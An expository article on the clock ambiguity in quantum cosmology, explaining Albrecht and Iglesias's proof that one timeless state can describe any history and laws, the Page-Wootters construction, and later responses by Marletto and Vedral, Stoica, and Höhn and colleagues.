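# Albrecht and Iglesias's clock ambiguity and the arbitrariness of physical laws

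## How one state of the universe can describe any history

The clock ambiguity is a result in quantum cosmology, which applies quantum theory to the universe as a whole. In several approaches, the universe has a single state that never changes. Physicists recover the passage of time by treating one part of the universe as a clock and describing the rest at each clock reading. The cosmologist Andreas Albrecht noticed that if one may pick any clock, the same unchanging state describes every possible history, including histories under laws of physics quite unlike the known ones.

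Albrecht (1994) gave the argument in two short subsections of a conference paper, *The Theory of Everything vs the Theory of Anything*. The paper also gave two other reasons for thinking that a correct fundamental theory might still leave the observed laws undetermined: such theories often have many stable vacuum states, and fluctuations of gravity may shift the strengths of forces. Albrecht and Iglesias (2007) treated the argument at greater length in *The clock ambiguity and the emergence of physical laws*, published in *Physical Review D* in 2008. According to Swarup (2014), in *The Accidental Universe*, Albrecht came upon the problem by accident, in a simple computer model of two interacting quantum systems. The model's clock was only a list of numbers, and Albrecht could change the physics completely by correlating the list differently with the other parts, without changing the overall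 quantum state. Albrecht told Science News, for *It's Likely That Times Are Changing*, that he and Iglesias had tried to show that the freedom to choose a clock contradicts itself, but that it did not.

### Why the state of the universe does not change

In quantum theory the state of a system is a vector, written |ψ⟩, in a space whose dimensions correspond to the alternatives open to the system. A basis is a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space. The simplest system, a qubit, has two basis vectors, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and its general state is a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |a|² and |b|² are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. The Hamiltonian H is the operator that gives the system's energies and also generates its change in time, through the Schrödinger equation:

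iħ d|ψ⟩/dt = H|ψ⟩

No operator represents the t in this equation, as Isham (1992) points out in *Canonical Quantum Gravity and the Problem of Time*. It is a background parameter taken over from Newton, external to the system. In a laboratory, a clock on the wall supplies it well enough, but the universe has nothing outside it that could serve as a clock.

General relativity has no such parameter either. Time there is one of four coordinates, and coordinates are labels that one may stretch or renumber without changing anything physical. Physicists call this freedom time-reparametrization invariance, and its odd consequence for quantum theory shows up already with a single particle, an example that Oreshkov and Bouvy (2026) give in *Time-reparameterisation invariant quantum evolution law*. Describe the particle's position and the reading t of a clock hand together, both as functions of an arbitrary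 label τ. In ordinary mechanics the actual motion makes the action, ∫L dt, stationary, where L is the Lagrangian (for simple systems, kinetic minus potential energy). Rewritten with the label, the action is ∫L (dt/dτ) dτ, and t has become a variable with a momentum of its own. Differentiating with respect to dt/dτ gives that momentum as minus the particle's energy, p_t = −H_R. So along every possible motion

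p_t + H_R = 0

and this vanishing sum is also, up to an arbitrary factor, the Hamiltonian that generates motion in τ.

Paul Dirac's recipe for quantizing such a theory turns the vanishing sum into an operator H and admits only those states that H sends to zero:

H|ψ⟩ = 0

This constraint makes the right-hand side of the Schrödinger equation zero when τ is the time, so the state does not change with τ. For general relativity, the same procedure gives the Wheeler–DeWitt equation. The state |ψ⟩ is then a vector in superspace, the state space of all the matter and geometry in the universe, with no time variable specified.

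Some physicists dispute the steps from the particle to the universe. Mozota Frauca (2023), in *Reassessing the problem of time of quantum gravity*, objects that the particle example works because time is among the variables from the start, whereas general relativity does not contain time in that way. His counterexample is a pair of oscillators written without a time variable. The standard recipe for quantizing them does not give the ordinary quantum theory of two oscillators. Oreshkov and Bouvy dispute a different step, using an evolution law that fixes the path of the state but not how fast the state moves along it. Their law needs no absolute time, and the global state still changes. If either objection holds for the real universe, the clock ambiguity can no longer start from a single unchanging vector. Quantum cosmologists have mostly kept the constraint, and Albrecht and Iglesias take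 it as given.

### Time from correlations

Don Page and William Wootters proposed in 1983 that an unchanging state can still contain change, in the form of correlations between its parts. The construction begins with a split of superspace into a clock C and the rest R, written S = C ⊗ R. The symbol ⊗ means that every basis vector of the whole is a pair, one clock vector and one vector of the rest. Let |t⟩ be the clock vector for the reading t. To find the state of the rest "at time t", take the part of |ψ⟩ in which the clock reads t and discard everything else:

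|ψ(t)⟩ = ⟨t|ψ⟩

Now suppose that the total Hamiltonian is a clock part plus a rest part with no term joining them, as in the particle example. For an ideal clock, whose Hamiltonian moves it steadily from each reading to the next, the clock part acts on the readings as −iħ∂/∂t. Applying ⟨t| to the constraint then gives

iħ ∂|ψ(t)⟩/∂t = H_R |ψ(t)⟩

which is the Schrödinger equation for the rest of the universe, with the clock reading where Newton's time used to be.

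Real clocks only approximate this. Isham reports a proof by William Unruh and Robert Wald that any clock whose energy has a lower limit has some chance of running backwards. The construction is still a sensible account of how people use time, since all anyone ever does is read a clock and note what else is the case. Classic papers in quantum cosmology take this approach, using the size of the expanding universe as the clock. In *Evolution without evolution, and without ambiguities*, Marletto and Vedral (2016) attribute the proposal's long neglect to the charge that it is ambiguous. The next section covers their reply to Albrecht.

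### The proof

Albrecht and Iglesias assume that superspace has finitely many dimensions, so that the clock has readings t_1, t_2 and so on up to some last one, and the rest has a finite basis of vectors |j⟩. Any state of the universe then has the form

|ψ⟩ = Σ α_ij |t_i⟩|j⟩

The numbers α_ij can be arranged in a table with one row for each clock reading. Row i, read as a vector, is the state of the rest of the universe at time t_i. The rows together give the whole history, so a different history corresponds to a different table.

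A different history can start from any state and follow any Hamiltonian, provided it fits the available number of ticks and dimensions. We calculate its state at each tick, write these states as the rows of a new table β_ij, and scale the table so that the sum of |β_ij|² equals the sum of |α_ij|². The scaling doesn't change any predictions, because every prediction in the Page-Wootters construction is a probability conditional on a clock reading, and these probabilities don't depend on the overall length of |ψ⟩.

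In the original basis the new table belongs to a different vector, |ψ′⟩ = Σ β_ij |t_i⟩|j⟩. The two vectors have the same length, so some unitary operator M, the complex version of a rotation, carries one to the other: M|ψ⟩ = |ψ′⟩. Undoing the rotation on both sides gives

|ψ⟩ = M⁻¹|ψ′⟩ = Σ β_ij M⁻¹(|t_i⟩|j⟩)

The left side is the original state, untouched. On the right are the new coefficients, attached to the vectors M⁻¹(|t_i⟩|j⟩). Those vectors are perpendicular, have unit length and span superspace, and each carries a pair of labels, i and j. A split needs nothing more than that. Call the vector with labels i and j |t_i⟩′|j⟩′, and it defines a new clock C′ and a new rest R′, with S = C′ ⊗ R′ and

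|ψ⟩ = Σ β_ij |t_i⟩′|j⟩′

Applying the Page-Wootters construction with the new split gives the new history. The constraint still holds because |ψ⟩ and H have not changed, although H may look very different when written in terms of C′ and R′. Albrecht concluded in 1994 that a suitable choice of clock yields "all possible states evolving according to all possible time evolutions".

Showing that one state can describe any history does not yet show that it can describe any laws. If the table is filled at random, the state of the rest of the universe jumps about from tick to tick. Albrecht and Iglesias at first took this to mean a different Hamiltonian at every step, but they withdrew that claim in *The clock ambiguity* (2008), crediting the physicist Glenn Starkman with the correction. A Hamiltonian determines how every possible state would evolve, and the table records the evolution of only one.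 If the rest of the universe has N dimensions, a Hamiltonian contains N² real numbers and each tick fixes only about 2N of them, so they conclude that one constant Hamiltonian can account for the whole history if there are fewer than N/2 ticks. They estimate that there have been roughly 10⁵³ ticks so far, and their N is exponentially larger.

The counting leaves out one condition. A constant Hamiltonian acting over equal ticks preserves the overlap between states, so the states at ticks 1 and 2 must overlap exactly as much as those at ticks 2 and 3. A random table will not quite satisfy this condition. The mismatch is tiny, because nearly all random vectors in such a large space are almost perpendicular to each other, but their "without loss of generality" is still a little strong. The problem doesn't arise for a table computed from a constant Hamiltonian.

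### Two qubits

The smallest case has a clock with two readings and a rest with two states. Stoica (2026), in *The clock ambiguity problem*, uses it for a further result about laws, but it also shows very clearly how the relabelling works. Take

|ψ⟩ = (|0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩)/√2

with the clock written first. When the clock reads 0 the rest is at 1, and when the clock reads 1 the rest is at 0. In this little universe the rest flips as the clock ticks.

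We can now relabel the basis with a controlled-NOT, which leaves the second qubit unchanged if the first is 0 and flips it if the first is 1.

| Clock reading | Old value of the rest | New value of the rest | Probability in \|ψ⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the new labels, the same vector is (|0⟩′|1⟩′ + |1⟩′|1⟩′)/√2. The rest of the universe is at 1 both when the clock reads 0 and when it reads 1, so it never changes.

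Both descriptions use the same clock readings but different observables for the rest. The new value of the rest is 1 exactly when the clock and the old value of the rest disagree. They disagree at both clock readings, so the new value is 1 at both. The entanglement between clock and rest that carried the history in the old description is absent from the new one, because entanglement depends on how the universe is divided into clock and rest.

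The same trick works for any two histories that give each clock reading the same weight. Applying a suitable rotation to the rest of the universe at each reading turns one history into the other and leaves the readings unchanged. The name "clock ambiguity" is therefore slightly misleading. Albrecht and Iglesias themselves remark that all the observables change from one description to another, along with the clock.

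### Bad clocks, good clocks and other ambiguities

Albrecht and Iglesias's proof covers terrible clocks, but it also supplies any number of excellent ones by which the universe evolves smoothly under different, orderly laws. They contrast this result with the effect of timing the world by a firefly's flashes, which would make everything appear to move in fits and starts only because the clock was bad. They write that one could build the superspace of the standard model of particle physics together with gravity, and a colleague following the same rules could find in it a world with a discarded theory of the weak force, or with technicolor, a rival account of how particles get their masses.

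The clock ambiguity comes from splits that drastically change the history and the laws, not from the variety of ordinary clocks. Wristwatches and pendulums agree, and Albrecht noted in 1994 that a large class of splits only replace one ordinary clock with another, which leaves the history and the laws the same.

In Swarup's article, the physicist Julian Barbour uses a classical example to explain why he doubts that changing the clock could change the laws so drastically. In a film of a swarm of bees, the distance between any two bees can set the speed of projection, and the swarm goes through the same successive arrangements whichever pair is chosen. Since quantum theories largely reflect the classical theories behind them, Barbour cannot see where wildly different ones would come from. He is right about the bees, but his example keeps the arrangements fixed and varies only the time variable.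 In the proof, the arrangements change as well, as they do in the two-qubit case. His objection works only if physicists have some justification for keeping the arrangements fixed.

Stoica (2026), in *The preferred-time problem in the conditional interpretation of time*, describes a related ambiguity that arises even with the split fixed, because the same clock system has many sets of readings. In the example above, one could read the first qubit in the basis |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The state is then (|+⟩|+⟩ − |−⟩|−⟩)/√2, and the rest passes from |+⟩ to |−⟩. This ambiguity is narrower than the clock ambiguity, because each new state of the rest has to be a superposition of the states in the old history, a limit that changing the split removes.

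### Objections and assumptions

Because the argument relies on Page-Wootters time, Albrecht answered three standard criticisms of that approach in 1994. One is that it gives time no meaning where nothing behaves like a good classical clock. Albrecht accepts this and is content for time to be a derived notion. Another is that if time is infinite, states in superspace have infinite length and cannot yield probabilities. Albrecht doubts that time is infinite, arguing that even an ever-expanding universe has some chance of a quantum fluctuation that closes it.

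The most serious criticism is Karel Kuchař's. Physicists need probabilities that link two times, such as the chance of finding a particle here at noon given that it was there at eleven, but projecting the clock onto one reading and then another gives zero. Albrecht's answer is to compare records, as a laboratory does. The particle's position at noon and a note of its position at eleven both belong to a single clock reading. Others have since proposed more technical repairs, but Altaie, Hodgson and Beige (2022) still consider the question open in their review *Time and Quantum Clocks*.

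The proof makes further assumptions, of which the finite, discrete superspace is probably the least troubling. Albrecht argues that no observation could tell a continuum from a sufficiently fine grid, though he and Iglesias allow that the continuum might contain something essential that their treatment misses. Stoica notes that the proof also works for a countably infinite basis, so it hardly depends on finiteness.

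The inner product, the rule that gives vectors their lengths and angles, is a harder matter. Without it, "rotation" means nothing and there is no M. Isham describes a family of approaches in which the space that finally yields probabilities may have little to do with the space in which one imposed the constraint, so one cannot take an inner product on all of superspace for granted. Albrecht himself suggested that the ambiguity might be reason enough to avoid defining such a product, but also that even a very conservative theory of the universe may bring one in implicitly. His remarks leave the question open. Giving up the inner product would also mean giving up the method described above for computing conditional probabilities from |ψ⟩, which already uses one.

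The argument also requires the freedom to choose the split, rather than keep the clock that the theory's builder designated. Albrecht and Iglesias defend this freedom by pointing to how cosmologists work on eternal inflation, a scenario in which quantum fluctuations dominate whole regions of the universe. There, the quantities that behave like ordinary observables, including time, depend on which piece of the quantum state one looks at, and researchers find them by looking for the right behaviour. Albrecht and Iglesias also argue that choosing a time before quantizing only moves the arbitrariness to an earlier stage, because nothing outside the universe singles out one choice.

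The proof requires every split to be as good as every other, but this reply shows only that the list of observables is not fixed in advance. To exhibit the split in which |ψ⟩ describes a technicolor world, one has to calculate the technicolor history first and build it into the operator M. |ψ⟩ contributes only its length. Albrecht came close to saying this in 1994, when he wrote that a state developing in time and a state in superspace seem to have very little to do with one another. He took this as a warning about theories of the universe, but one could equally take it as a sign that a physical theory has to specify more than a vector and a constraint.

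## Whether a proper clock removes the ambiguity

Albrecht and Iglesias's proof keeps the state of the universe fixed but puts no condition on the form of its Hamiltonian, H. In the old split, H may be the sum of a clock part and a rest part. But it will usually contain an extra term coupling the new clock C′ to the new rest R′ when written in terms of the new split. The Page-Wootters derivation of the Schrödinger equation assumes there is no such term, so the constraint no longer yields the history in the new split. Perhaps we can rule out all the unwanted splits by requiring a proper clock, one that doesn't interact with what it times.

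### Marletto and Vedral's uniqueness argument

Marletto and Vedral made this case in 2016. They fix both H and |ψ⟩ and impose the noninteraction condition:

H = H_C ⊗ 1 + 1 ⊗ H_R

The clock also needs an observable T, the position of its hand, with [T, H_C] = i in units where ħ = 1. The bracket stands for TH_C − H_CT, and the condition means that H_C moves the hand forward at a steady rate. Setting a real clock requires interacting with it, but they reply that nobody uses a clock to tell time while setting it.

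Suppose one such split exists and a rotation M turns it into another split. If M acts on the clock and the rest separately, the two subsystems stay the same and only the clock's hand changes, which in their view just makes the clock poorer. If M commutes with H (MH = HM), they take its effect on |ψ⟩ to be trivial. Any other M mixes the clock and the rest, and they argue that H then acquires an interaction term in the new split. The new rest no longer obeys a Schrödinger equation with a constant Hamiltonian, so the new clock fails the test. They conclude that the good split, if there is one, is unique.

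They dismiss the rotations that commute with H too quickly, as the Hamiltonian from their own two-qubit example shows. Let H = σ_z ⊗ 1 + 1 ⊗ σ_z, where σ_z has the value +1 on |0⟩ and −1 on |1⟩. The constraint allows every state a|0⟩|1⟩ + b|1⟩|0⟩, since the energies cancel in each term. If the first qubit is the clock and its two readings are |+⟩ and |−⟩, the second qubit passes from a|1⟩ + b|0⟩ to a|1⟩ − b|0⟩. These states are perpendicular when a = b, but when b is much smaller than a, the second qubit hardly changes. Some rotation turns one case into the other, and it commutes with H because all these states have total energy zero. The new split has the same two Hamiltonians and no interaction, yet it gives a different history. Stoica proves more generally that, for ideal clocks, a change of split can turn any history under a given law into any other history under that law, while H keeps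 its form.

### How an ideal clock hides the laws

Stoica's main result concerns the remaining rotations, the ones that were supposed to bring in an interaction. Take

S = exp(iT ⊗ H_R)

(the letter is Stoica's and has nothing to do with the S of superspace). This operator doesn't commute with H, and it does mix clock and rest, since it rotates the rest by an amount that depends on the clock reading. Its effect on the Hamiltonian takes three lines:

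S H_C S⁻¹ = H_C − H_R

S H_R S⁻¹ = H_R

S (H_C + H_R) S⁻¹ = H_C

The −H_R term comes from [T, H_C] = i, while H_R is unchanged because it commutes with S. If we use S instead of M to define a new split, the Hamiltonian of the universe has only a clock part, so the clock and the new rest don't interact, and nothing in the rest ever changes. Conversely, a further rotation exp(−iT ⊗ K) gives the rest any Hamiltonian K we like.

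For example, if a free particle of mass m has position X and momentum P, its position in the new split is X − TP/m, where TP/m is the distance it has travelled since the clock read zero. The new position is therefore the particle's starting point, which doesn't change.

Albrecht and Iglesias proved an ambiguity of histories, and Stoica also proves a separate ambiguity of laws. The same total Hamiltonian can describe a noninteracting clock plus a remaining system with any Hamiltonian, so requiring the clock not to interact with the rest doesn't determine the laws.

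The reason is that a rotation can turn one Hamiltonian into another if both have the same energies, with equally many independent states at each. (For continuous energies the precise condition is a little stronger, and Stoica checks it.) If the clock and the rest don't interact, every total energy is the sum of a clock energy and a rest energy. An ideal clock's energies are all the real numbers, and adding a rest energy to each of them gives all the real numbers again. H therefore has the same energies whatever H_R is, and, up to a rotation, it depends only on the dimension of the rest's state space. The state space of one particle on a line has the same infinite dimension as that of any number of particles in any number of spatial dimensions, so the ambiguity covers all of them.

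A similar result holds for clocks that advance in discrete ticks. An operator U that advances everything by one tick replaces the Hamiltonian. In the two-qubit universe of the previous section, the clock and the rest both flip at each tick, so U = σ_x ⊗ σ_x, where σ_x exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. The controlled-NOT turns this into σ_x ⊗ 1, so the clock still flips but the rest does not change. Stoica extends this to any number of ticks, provided the rest returns to its initial state each time the clock completes a cycle.

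### Finite clocks, real clocks and clocks that interact

The discrete result treats the tick as basic. Written with Hamiltonians, the two laws are σ_x ⊗ 1 + 1 ⊗ σ_x, with energies −2, 0, 0 and 2, and σ_x ⊗ 1, with energies −1, −1, 1 and 1. Because their energies differ, no rotation can turn one Hamiltonian into the other. Stoica answers that a world with only two instants has nothing between them that could single out a Hamiltonian. That seems fair for such a world, but not for a finite clock with a given Hamiltonian running in continuous time. There, H and H_C fix the energies of the rest. The lowest total energy minus the lowest clock energy is the lowest rest energy. Once every sum containing that rest energy is removed, the lowest remaining total minus the lowest clock energy is the next rest energy, and so on.

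For finite clocks, then, the laws are unambiguous, as Marletto and Vedral claim, but the two-qubit example shows that the histories remain ambiguous. Their own argument covers only ideal clocks, which satisfy [T, H_C] = i, and no finite clock can satisfy this relation.

Ridley and Cohen (2025) explain in *Two times or none?* that a perfectly sharp T requires a clock whose energy has no lower limit, so more realistic models use clocks whose readings overlap slightly. Stoica argues that admitting unsharp or interacting clocks only adds to the available splits and can't remove the ambiguity without further physical restrictions. But a lower limit on the clock's energy is a well-motivated restriction of this kind. If the clock's energies run from zero upwards, with one state at each, the number of independent states at total energy E is the number of energy levels of the rest at or below E. This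 number goes up at every level of the rest, so H determines the energies of H_R, and choosing a new clock with the same energies as the old one can't change them. The ambiguity of laws in its full strength thus seems to depend on an idealization that no physical clock satisfies, although the ambiguity of histories does not.

A system may also have no split into a clock and a remainder that don't interact. Höhn, Smith and Lock (2019), in *The Trinity of Relational Quantum Dynamics*, accept Marletto and Vedral's uniqueness claim but doubt that it applies to typical systems. They argue classically that if the clock and the remainder have one position and one momentum each and don't interact, both move regularly. No change of variables turns chaotic motion into regular motion, so a chaotic system can't be split this way. For finite quantum systems, one can reach the same conclusion from the energies.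 If two qubits don't interact, their lowest and highest total energies add up to the same number as the middle two, which is almost never true of four energies picked at random.

*The problem with 'The Problem of Time'* (2018) raises the more practical objection that the Page-Wootters construction only makes sense with a clock that interacts, and that the ambiguity must be addressed again for interacting clocks. It suggests that interactions leave records, which give time the same direction whichever clock one chooses. This may settle the arrow of time, but it would not be enough to determine the laws of physics.

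In general, as Ridley and Cohen show, an interaction adds a term to the Schrödinger equation that links the state at one clock reading to the states at all the others. But if the interaction depends only on the current reading, the equation keeps its ordinary form, with a Hamiltonian that changes over time. Marletto and Vedral allow weak interactions in practice, which requires a limit on how strong they can be, but the uniqueness argument doesn't provide one.

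### Is it only a change of picture?

With a number t in place of T, the operator exp(iT ⊗ H_R) converts the Schrödinger picture, in which states change over time, into the Heisenberg picture, in which observables change instead. The two pictures make identical predictions. Höhn and colleagues use exp(iT ⊗ H_R) itself for this conversion and call it the "trivialization map". So Stoica's frozen world may just be the original world in the Heisenberg picture.

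S is only a change of picture if we transform the observables too. If we identify the particle's present position with the new position plus TP/m, the particle also moves in the frozen description. Without that identification, the new position has all the formal properties of the old one, and there is no reason to prefer either. Stoica replies that even if S is a change of picture, |ψ⟩ and H do not determine which split gives the Schrödinger picture. I think this reply is correct, but it shifts the dispute to which operator represents which physical quantity. We need to know that to distinguish a change of laws from a change of labels, and neither side gets it from the clock.

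### Saying which operator is position

Stoica's remedy is to supply this knowledge. For a particle on a line, we name four operators on the whole of superspace: T for the clock's hand, C for its energy, X for position and P for momentum. They satisfy [T, C] = [X, P] = i, all other pairs commute, and

H = C + P²/2m + V(X)

where V is the potential energy. These operators determine the split, and they turn |ψ⟩ into an ordinary wavefunction, the amplitude for finding the particle at x when the clock reads t. The equations alone would not be enough. A rotation that commutes with H produces four other operators that satisfy all the same equations but give a different wavefunction. We have to say which operator is position.

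Some freedom remains in how to split the clock from the rest of the system, as it should. An observer moving at speed v uses X − vT as the position, which mixes the clock with the rest. Observers in relative motion therefore use inequivalent splits, even in Galilean physics. For a free particle, neither split contains an interaction, so a unique split would rule out one of two valid observers.

Stoica uses an argument from records to reject the view that every split is an equally valid view of the same world. Suppose that someone's memory contains the record "the apple is red", and the apple is red. By the theorem about histories, another split of the same |ψ⟩ describes the same memory next to a blue apple, or next to something that isn't an apple. If all these descriptions were equally valid, the contents of a memory would have no connection with what is around it, and nobody could know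 anything about their surroundings, but people evidently do.

The conclusion is sensible, but the argument needs an extra premise. Marletto and Vedral describe an observer who starts with a blank memory and then makes a series of measurements. In that history the records match the events, even though other histories with false records exist. The existence of those other histories implies general ignorance only if we assume that an observer is about as likely to be in one history as in another, and neither |ψ⟩ nor H provides these probabilities.

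Once position is on the list of named operators, the remedy also assumes space and its number of dimensions, which Albrecht and Iglesias had hoped to derive. Stoica is content with this because ordinary quantum theory has always specified its observables.

### Clocks as reference frames

Höhn and colleagues offer a different view, in which a clock is a reference frame and having many of them is no more troubling than having many coordinate systems. They call |ψ⟩ "clock-neutral" rather than timeless, because it describes the world before anyone has chosen a clock. Suppose that the universe contains two clocks, A and B, and a system Q, with the constraint

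(H_A + H_B + H_Q)|ψ⟩ = 0

Conditioning on a reading of A gives the state of B and Q at that time. The constraint makes this state alone enough to reconstruct |ψ⟩, and one can then condition on B instead. The two descriptions may look quite different. For example, if B is in a superposition of readings relative to A, the evolution of Q may be a superposition of evolutions.

The "trinity" in their title refers to three formalisms that they prove describe the same physics: the Page-Wootters construction, its Heisenberg version, and a formalism built on observables that commute with the constraint, such as "the position of Q when A reads noon". They also use the equivalence to derive the ordinary probabilities linking two times, in response to Kuchař's criticism.

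It also bears on another of Kuchař's objections, the multiple-choice problem. One way to build a quantum theory of gravity is to pick a time variable in the classical theory, such as the size of the universe, and quantize the rest. Different choices can lead to inequivalent Schrödinger equations, and so to different quantum theories. This reflects a general theorem, due to Groenewold and van Hove, that quantizing one classical system in two sets of variables does not in general give equivalent results. The clock ambiguity, by contrast, arises within a single quantum theory. Höhn and colleagues quantize everything first and choose the clock afterwards, so their clocks all share one quantum theory, but they still have to choose which variables to use when quantizing.

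This view doesn't extend to the clock ambiguity, however. The method starts with A, B and Q, whose Hamiltonians and observables are known, and translates between them. It gives no reason to regard a split constructed with M, or with exp(−iT ⊗ K), as another perspective on the same world. Stoica also accepts the clock-neutral state, provided its observables are named.

The proofs also assume clocks that do not interact with the system they time. A companion paper, *Equivalence of approaches to relational quantum dynamics in relativistic settings* (2020), extends the proofs to clocks whose energy is quadratic in momentum, a class that includes some relativistic models. Interactions can make a clock slow down and turn back, and Höhn and colleagues expect that describing the full history would then require changing clocks partway and patching the pieces together.

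One of their results makes the split between clock and rest look less important. On states that satisfy the constraint, H_C equals −H_R, so the only independent observable belonging to the clock alone is already an observable of the rest. The split is needed to write down the constraint, but it does not carry over to the states that satisfy it. If that is right, there may be no fact about which split is the true one, but the question of which observables are which remains.

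### One clock, many times

Fixing the split still leaves the preferred-time problem, which is how to choose the clock's hand. Stoica points out that T + f(H_C) satisfies the same condition as T for any function f, because f(H_C) commutes with H_C. A constant f only resets the zero of time, but any other f changes the history. Marletto and Vedral's remark about poorer clocks doesn't settle the choice, since the new hand moves under H_C exactly as steadily as the old one.

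H_C acts on |ψ⟩ as −H_R does, so changing the hand in this way applies the same rotation, built from H_R, to every state in the history. The new history still obeys the same Schrödinger equation and has the same probabilities for energy, but almost everything else may differ. If f is a sine wave of the right period, each new state is a superposition of the world as it is today, as it was yesterday, as it will be tomorrow, and so on.

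Stoica doesn't think naming the observables is allowed this time. Declaring that T is time would assume what the Page-Wootters construction was meant to explain. He looks for time in the rest of the universe, in tree rings, carbon-14, planetary orbits and the cosmic background radiation. Nobody in the world could consult a noninteracting clock anyway. Differences that people can observe between today and yesterday determine which hand of the clock is the right one. A separate clock is then redundant, and C and R become different variables of one world, much as a particle's x coordinate is separate from its y and z.

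This is closer to how people tell the time, but it also rests on assumptions. Many sets of observables are stable enough to serve as records, and Stoica holds that only their physical meaning distinguishes the ones we use. Unruh and Wald's result about clocks running backwards also applies to the world's own clock. Stoica accepts this and drops the requirement that the clock always move forward.

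## Looking for known physics in a random Hamiltonian

Stoica recovers ordinary physics by specifying which operator represents position. Albrecht and Iglesias wanted to avoid any such specification. They accepted that all ways of splitting a system into a clock and the rest are equally good, and asked whether most splits might still yield something like the known laws.

### What observers need

A clock picked at random gives a random history and, Albrecht and Iglesias argue, a random Hamiltonian. Most of the resulting worlds seem unable to support observers. People are tiny parts of the universe that hold together for decades and get by with very crude models of everything else. Someone can dodge or board a bus while knowing nothing about its atoms. Under a typical Hamiltonian, the person and the bus would interact with each other as strongly as the parts within each do, and neither would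 last. Observers therefore need quasi-separability, meaning that small subsystems interact weakly enough with their surroundings to keep their identity. Albrecht and Iglesias do not try to guess what life in general requires, but they point out that an automatic data recorder needs quasi-separability as much as a person does.

In the known world, locality supplies it. The Hamiltonian has the form

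H = ∫ ℋ(x) d³x

so each point of space contributes its own term, and things in different places mostly leave each other alone. Gravity and electromagnetism do reach far, but matter is neutral overall, and gravity takes a very long time to do its worst, such as dragging the Earth into the Sun.

Albrecht and Iglesias conjecture that locality is the best way to get quasi-separability. If so, and if we reason as randomly selected observers, we should expect to find ourselves under local laws, which would make local field theory a prediction. They hope that other known physics would follow. Locality fixes the relation between a particle's spin and its statistics, and massless particles of spin one seem to require gauge symmetry. Gravity might emerge because random systems that look local would more often have complicated distances between their points than simple ones. They offer no calculations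 for these further steps.

### One Hamiltonian for a whole history

The proposal needs laws that stay the same from tick to tick, which the earlier counting argument allows if there are fewer than N/2 ticks. Albrecht and Iglesias estimate 10⁵³ ticks by dividing the age of the universe, about 1/(10⁻⁴² GeV) in units where ħ = 1, by the shortest time that cosmic rays probe, 1/(10¹¹ GeV). (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the energy in a proton's mass.) Using the Planck time instead raises the estimate to about 10⁶¹, which is still far below N/2 because N is at least exp(10⁵²).

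The condition on overlaps mentioned earlier rules out some histories however large N is. Suppose the rest of the universe is in the state |0⟩ at the first two ticks and |1⟩ at the third. A constant Hamiltonian that takes |0⟩ to |0⟩ in the first step can't take |0⟩ to |1⟩ in a second step of the same length. For a random history, a tiny adjustment makes all 10⁵³ states exactly perpendicular, and some constant Hamiltonian then steps through them in order. That Hamiltonian reproduces the original history very closely but not exactly.

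The clock's ticks fix so few of the N² numbers in the Hamiltonian that practically all of them remain free, so the kind of Hamiltonian depends on how those numbers are chosen. Albrecht and Iglesias expect it to be random, and probably closer to Gaussian than the history itself, because each entry would combine many random numbers. A random Hamiltonian is a natural choice, but the ticks don't require it.

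### Two densities of states

Two Hamiltonians with the same energies differ only by a rotation. If a random Hamiltonian had all the energies of the standard model, some choice of observables would turn it into the standard model. Albrecht and Iglesias therefore compare Hamiltonians by their energies, using the density of states dN/dE, the number of energy levels per unit of energy.

For a large Hermitian matrix with N_H rows and random entries, the density of states approaches a shape known as the Wigner semicircle:

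dN/dE = (2N_H/πE_M) √(1 − (E/E_M)²)

Most levels lie near the middle, and there are none beyond ±E_M.

Nobody knows the corresponding curve for the standard model, so they use a free field, one whose particles don't interact. In one dimension of space, a massless field in a box has modes with energies Δk, 2Δk, 3Δk and so on, and each mode can hold any number of particles. The number of states with total energy nΔk is then the number of ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers. There are 42 ways for n = 10 and over 190 million for n = 100. For large n, the Hardy–Ramanujan formula makes this count grow as the exponential of √n, and they generalize it to

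dN/dE = (B/E) exp[b(E/Δk)^α]

One curve is a dome, and the other climbs ever more steeply. To make them agree, Albrecht and Iglesias look only at a narrow range around E_0, the energy of the observable universe, which they put at 10⁸⁰ GeV, and adjust two numbers. The matrix size N_H sets the height of the dome, and an offset E_S shifts it along the energy axis until the slopes also agree. If gravity is ignored, the offset has no observable effect because it changes every energy by the same amount.

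Their illustration uses E_M = 10, B = b = 1, α = 1/2 and Δk = 0.001. They give no value for E_0 in the text, but the results fit E_0 = 2. At this energy, the field theory's density is ½ exp(√2000), about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, and the ratio of its slope to its height is (½√2000 − 1)/2, about 10.7. Matching this ratio puts the centre of the dome at E_S = 11.9533, and matching the height then requires N_H = 2.15 × 10²¹.

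The lower edge of the dome is therefore at 1.9533, just 0.0467 below E_0. The random Hamiltonian has no states below that edge, while the field theory's states continue down to its ground state. Albrecht and Iglesias acknowledge that their approximation lacks the ground state, on which much of field theory depends. They think it might be sufficient to approximate a stretch of the spectrum wide enough to cover all observed phenomena.

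### How wide the match is

How wide that stretch can be depends on temperature. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of available states, so the slope of the density divided by its height is 1/T, as Albrecht and Iglesias note in their second paper. At a small distance x from E_0, the field theory's density is proportional to exp(x/T) and the dome's to √(1 + 2x/T). To second order these are

1 + x/T + ½(x/T)² and 1 + x/T − ½(x/T)²

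The curves have the same height and slope but bend in opposite directions, and they differ by (x/T)². The match therefore holds only in a window much narrower than the temperature, which is about 0.094 in the illustration.

For the real universe, their formula for the mismatch is [(E_0/Δk)^α ΔE/E_0]², where ΔE is the width of the window. Apart from factors of order one, this is (ΔE/T)². They take ΔE to be 10³ GeV, from particle accelerators, or 10¹¹ GeV, from cosmic rays. For Δk they use either 10⁻⁴² GeV, which corresponds to a box the size of the observable universe, or 10⁻²⁵ GeV, an upper limit on the mass of the photon. The second value is hard to combine with E_0, because a box about 12 million kilometres across would have to hold the energy of the whole universe. The table uses Δk = 10⁻⁴² GeV.

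| α | T (GeV) | ΔE (GeV) | ΔE/T | (ΔE/T)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻³² |
| 1/2 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 3/4 | 10⁻¹¹·⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁴·⁵ | 10²⁹ |
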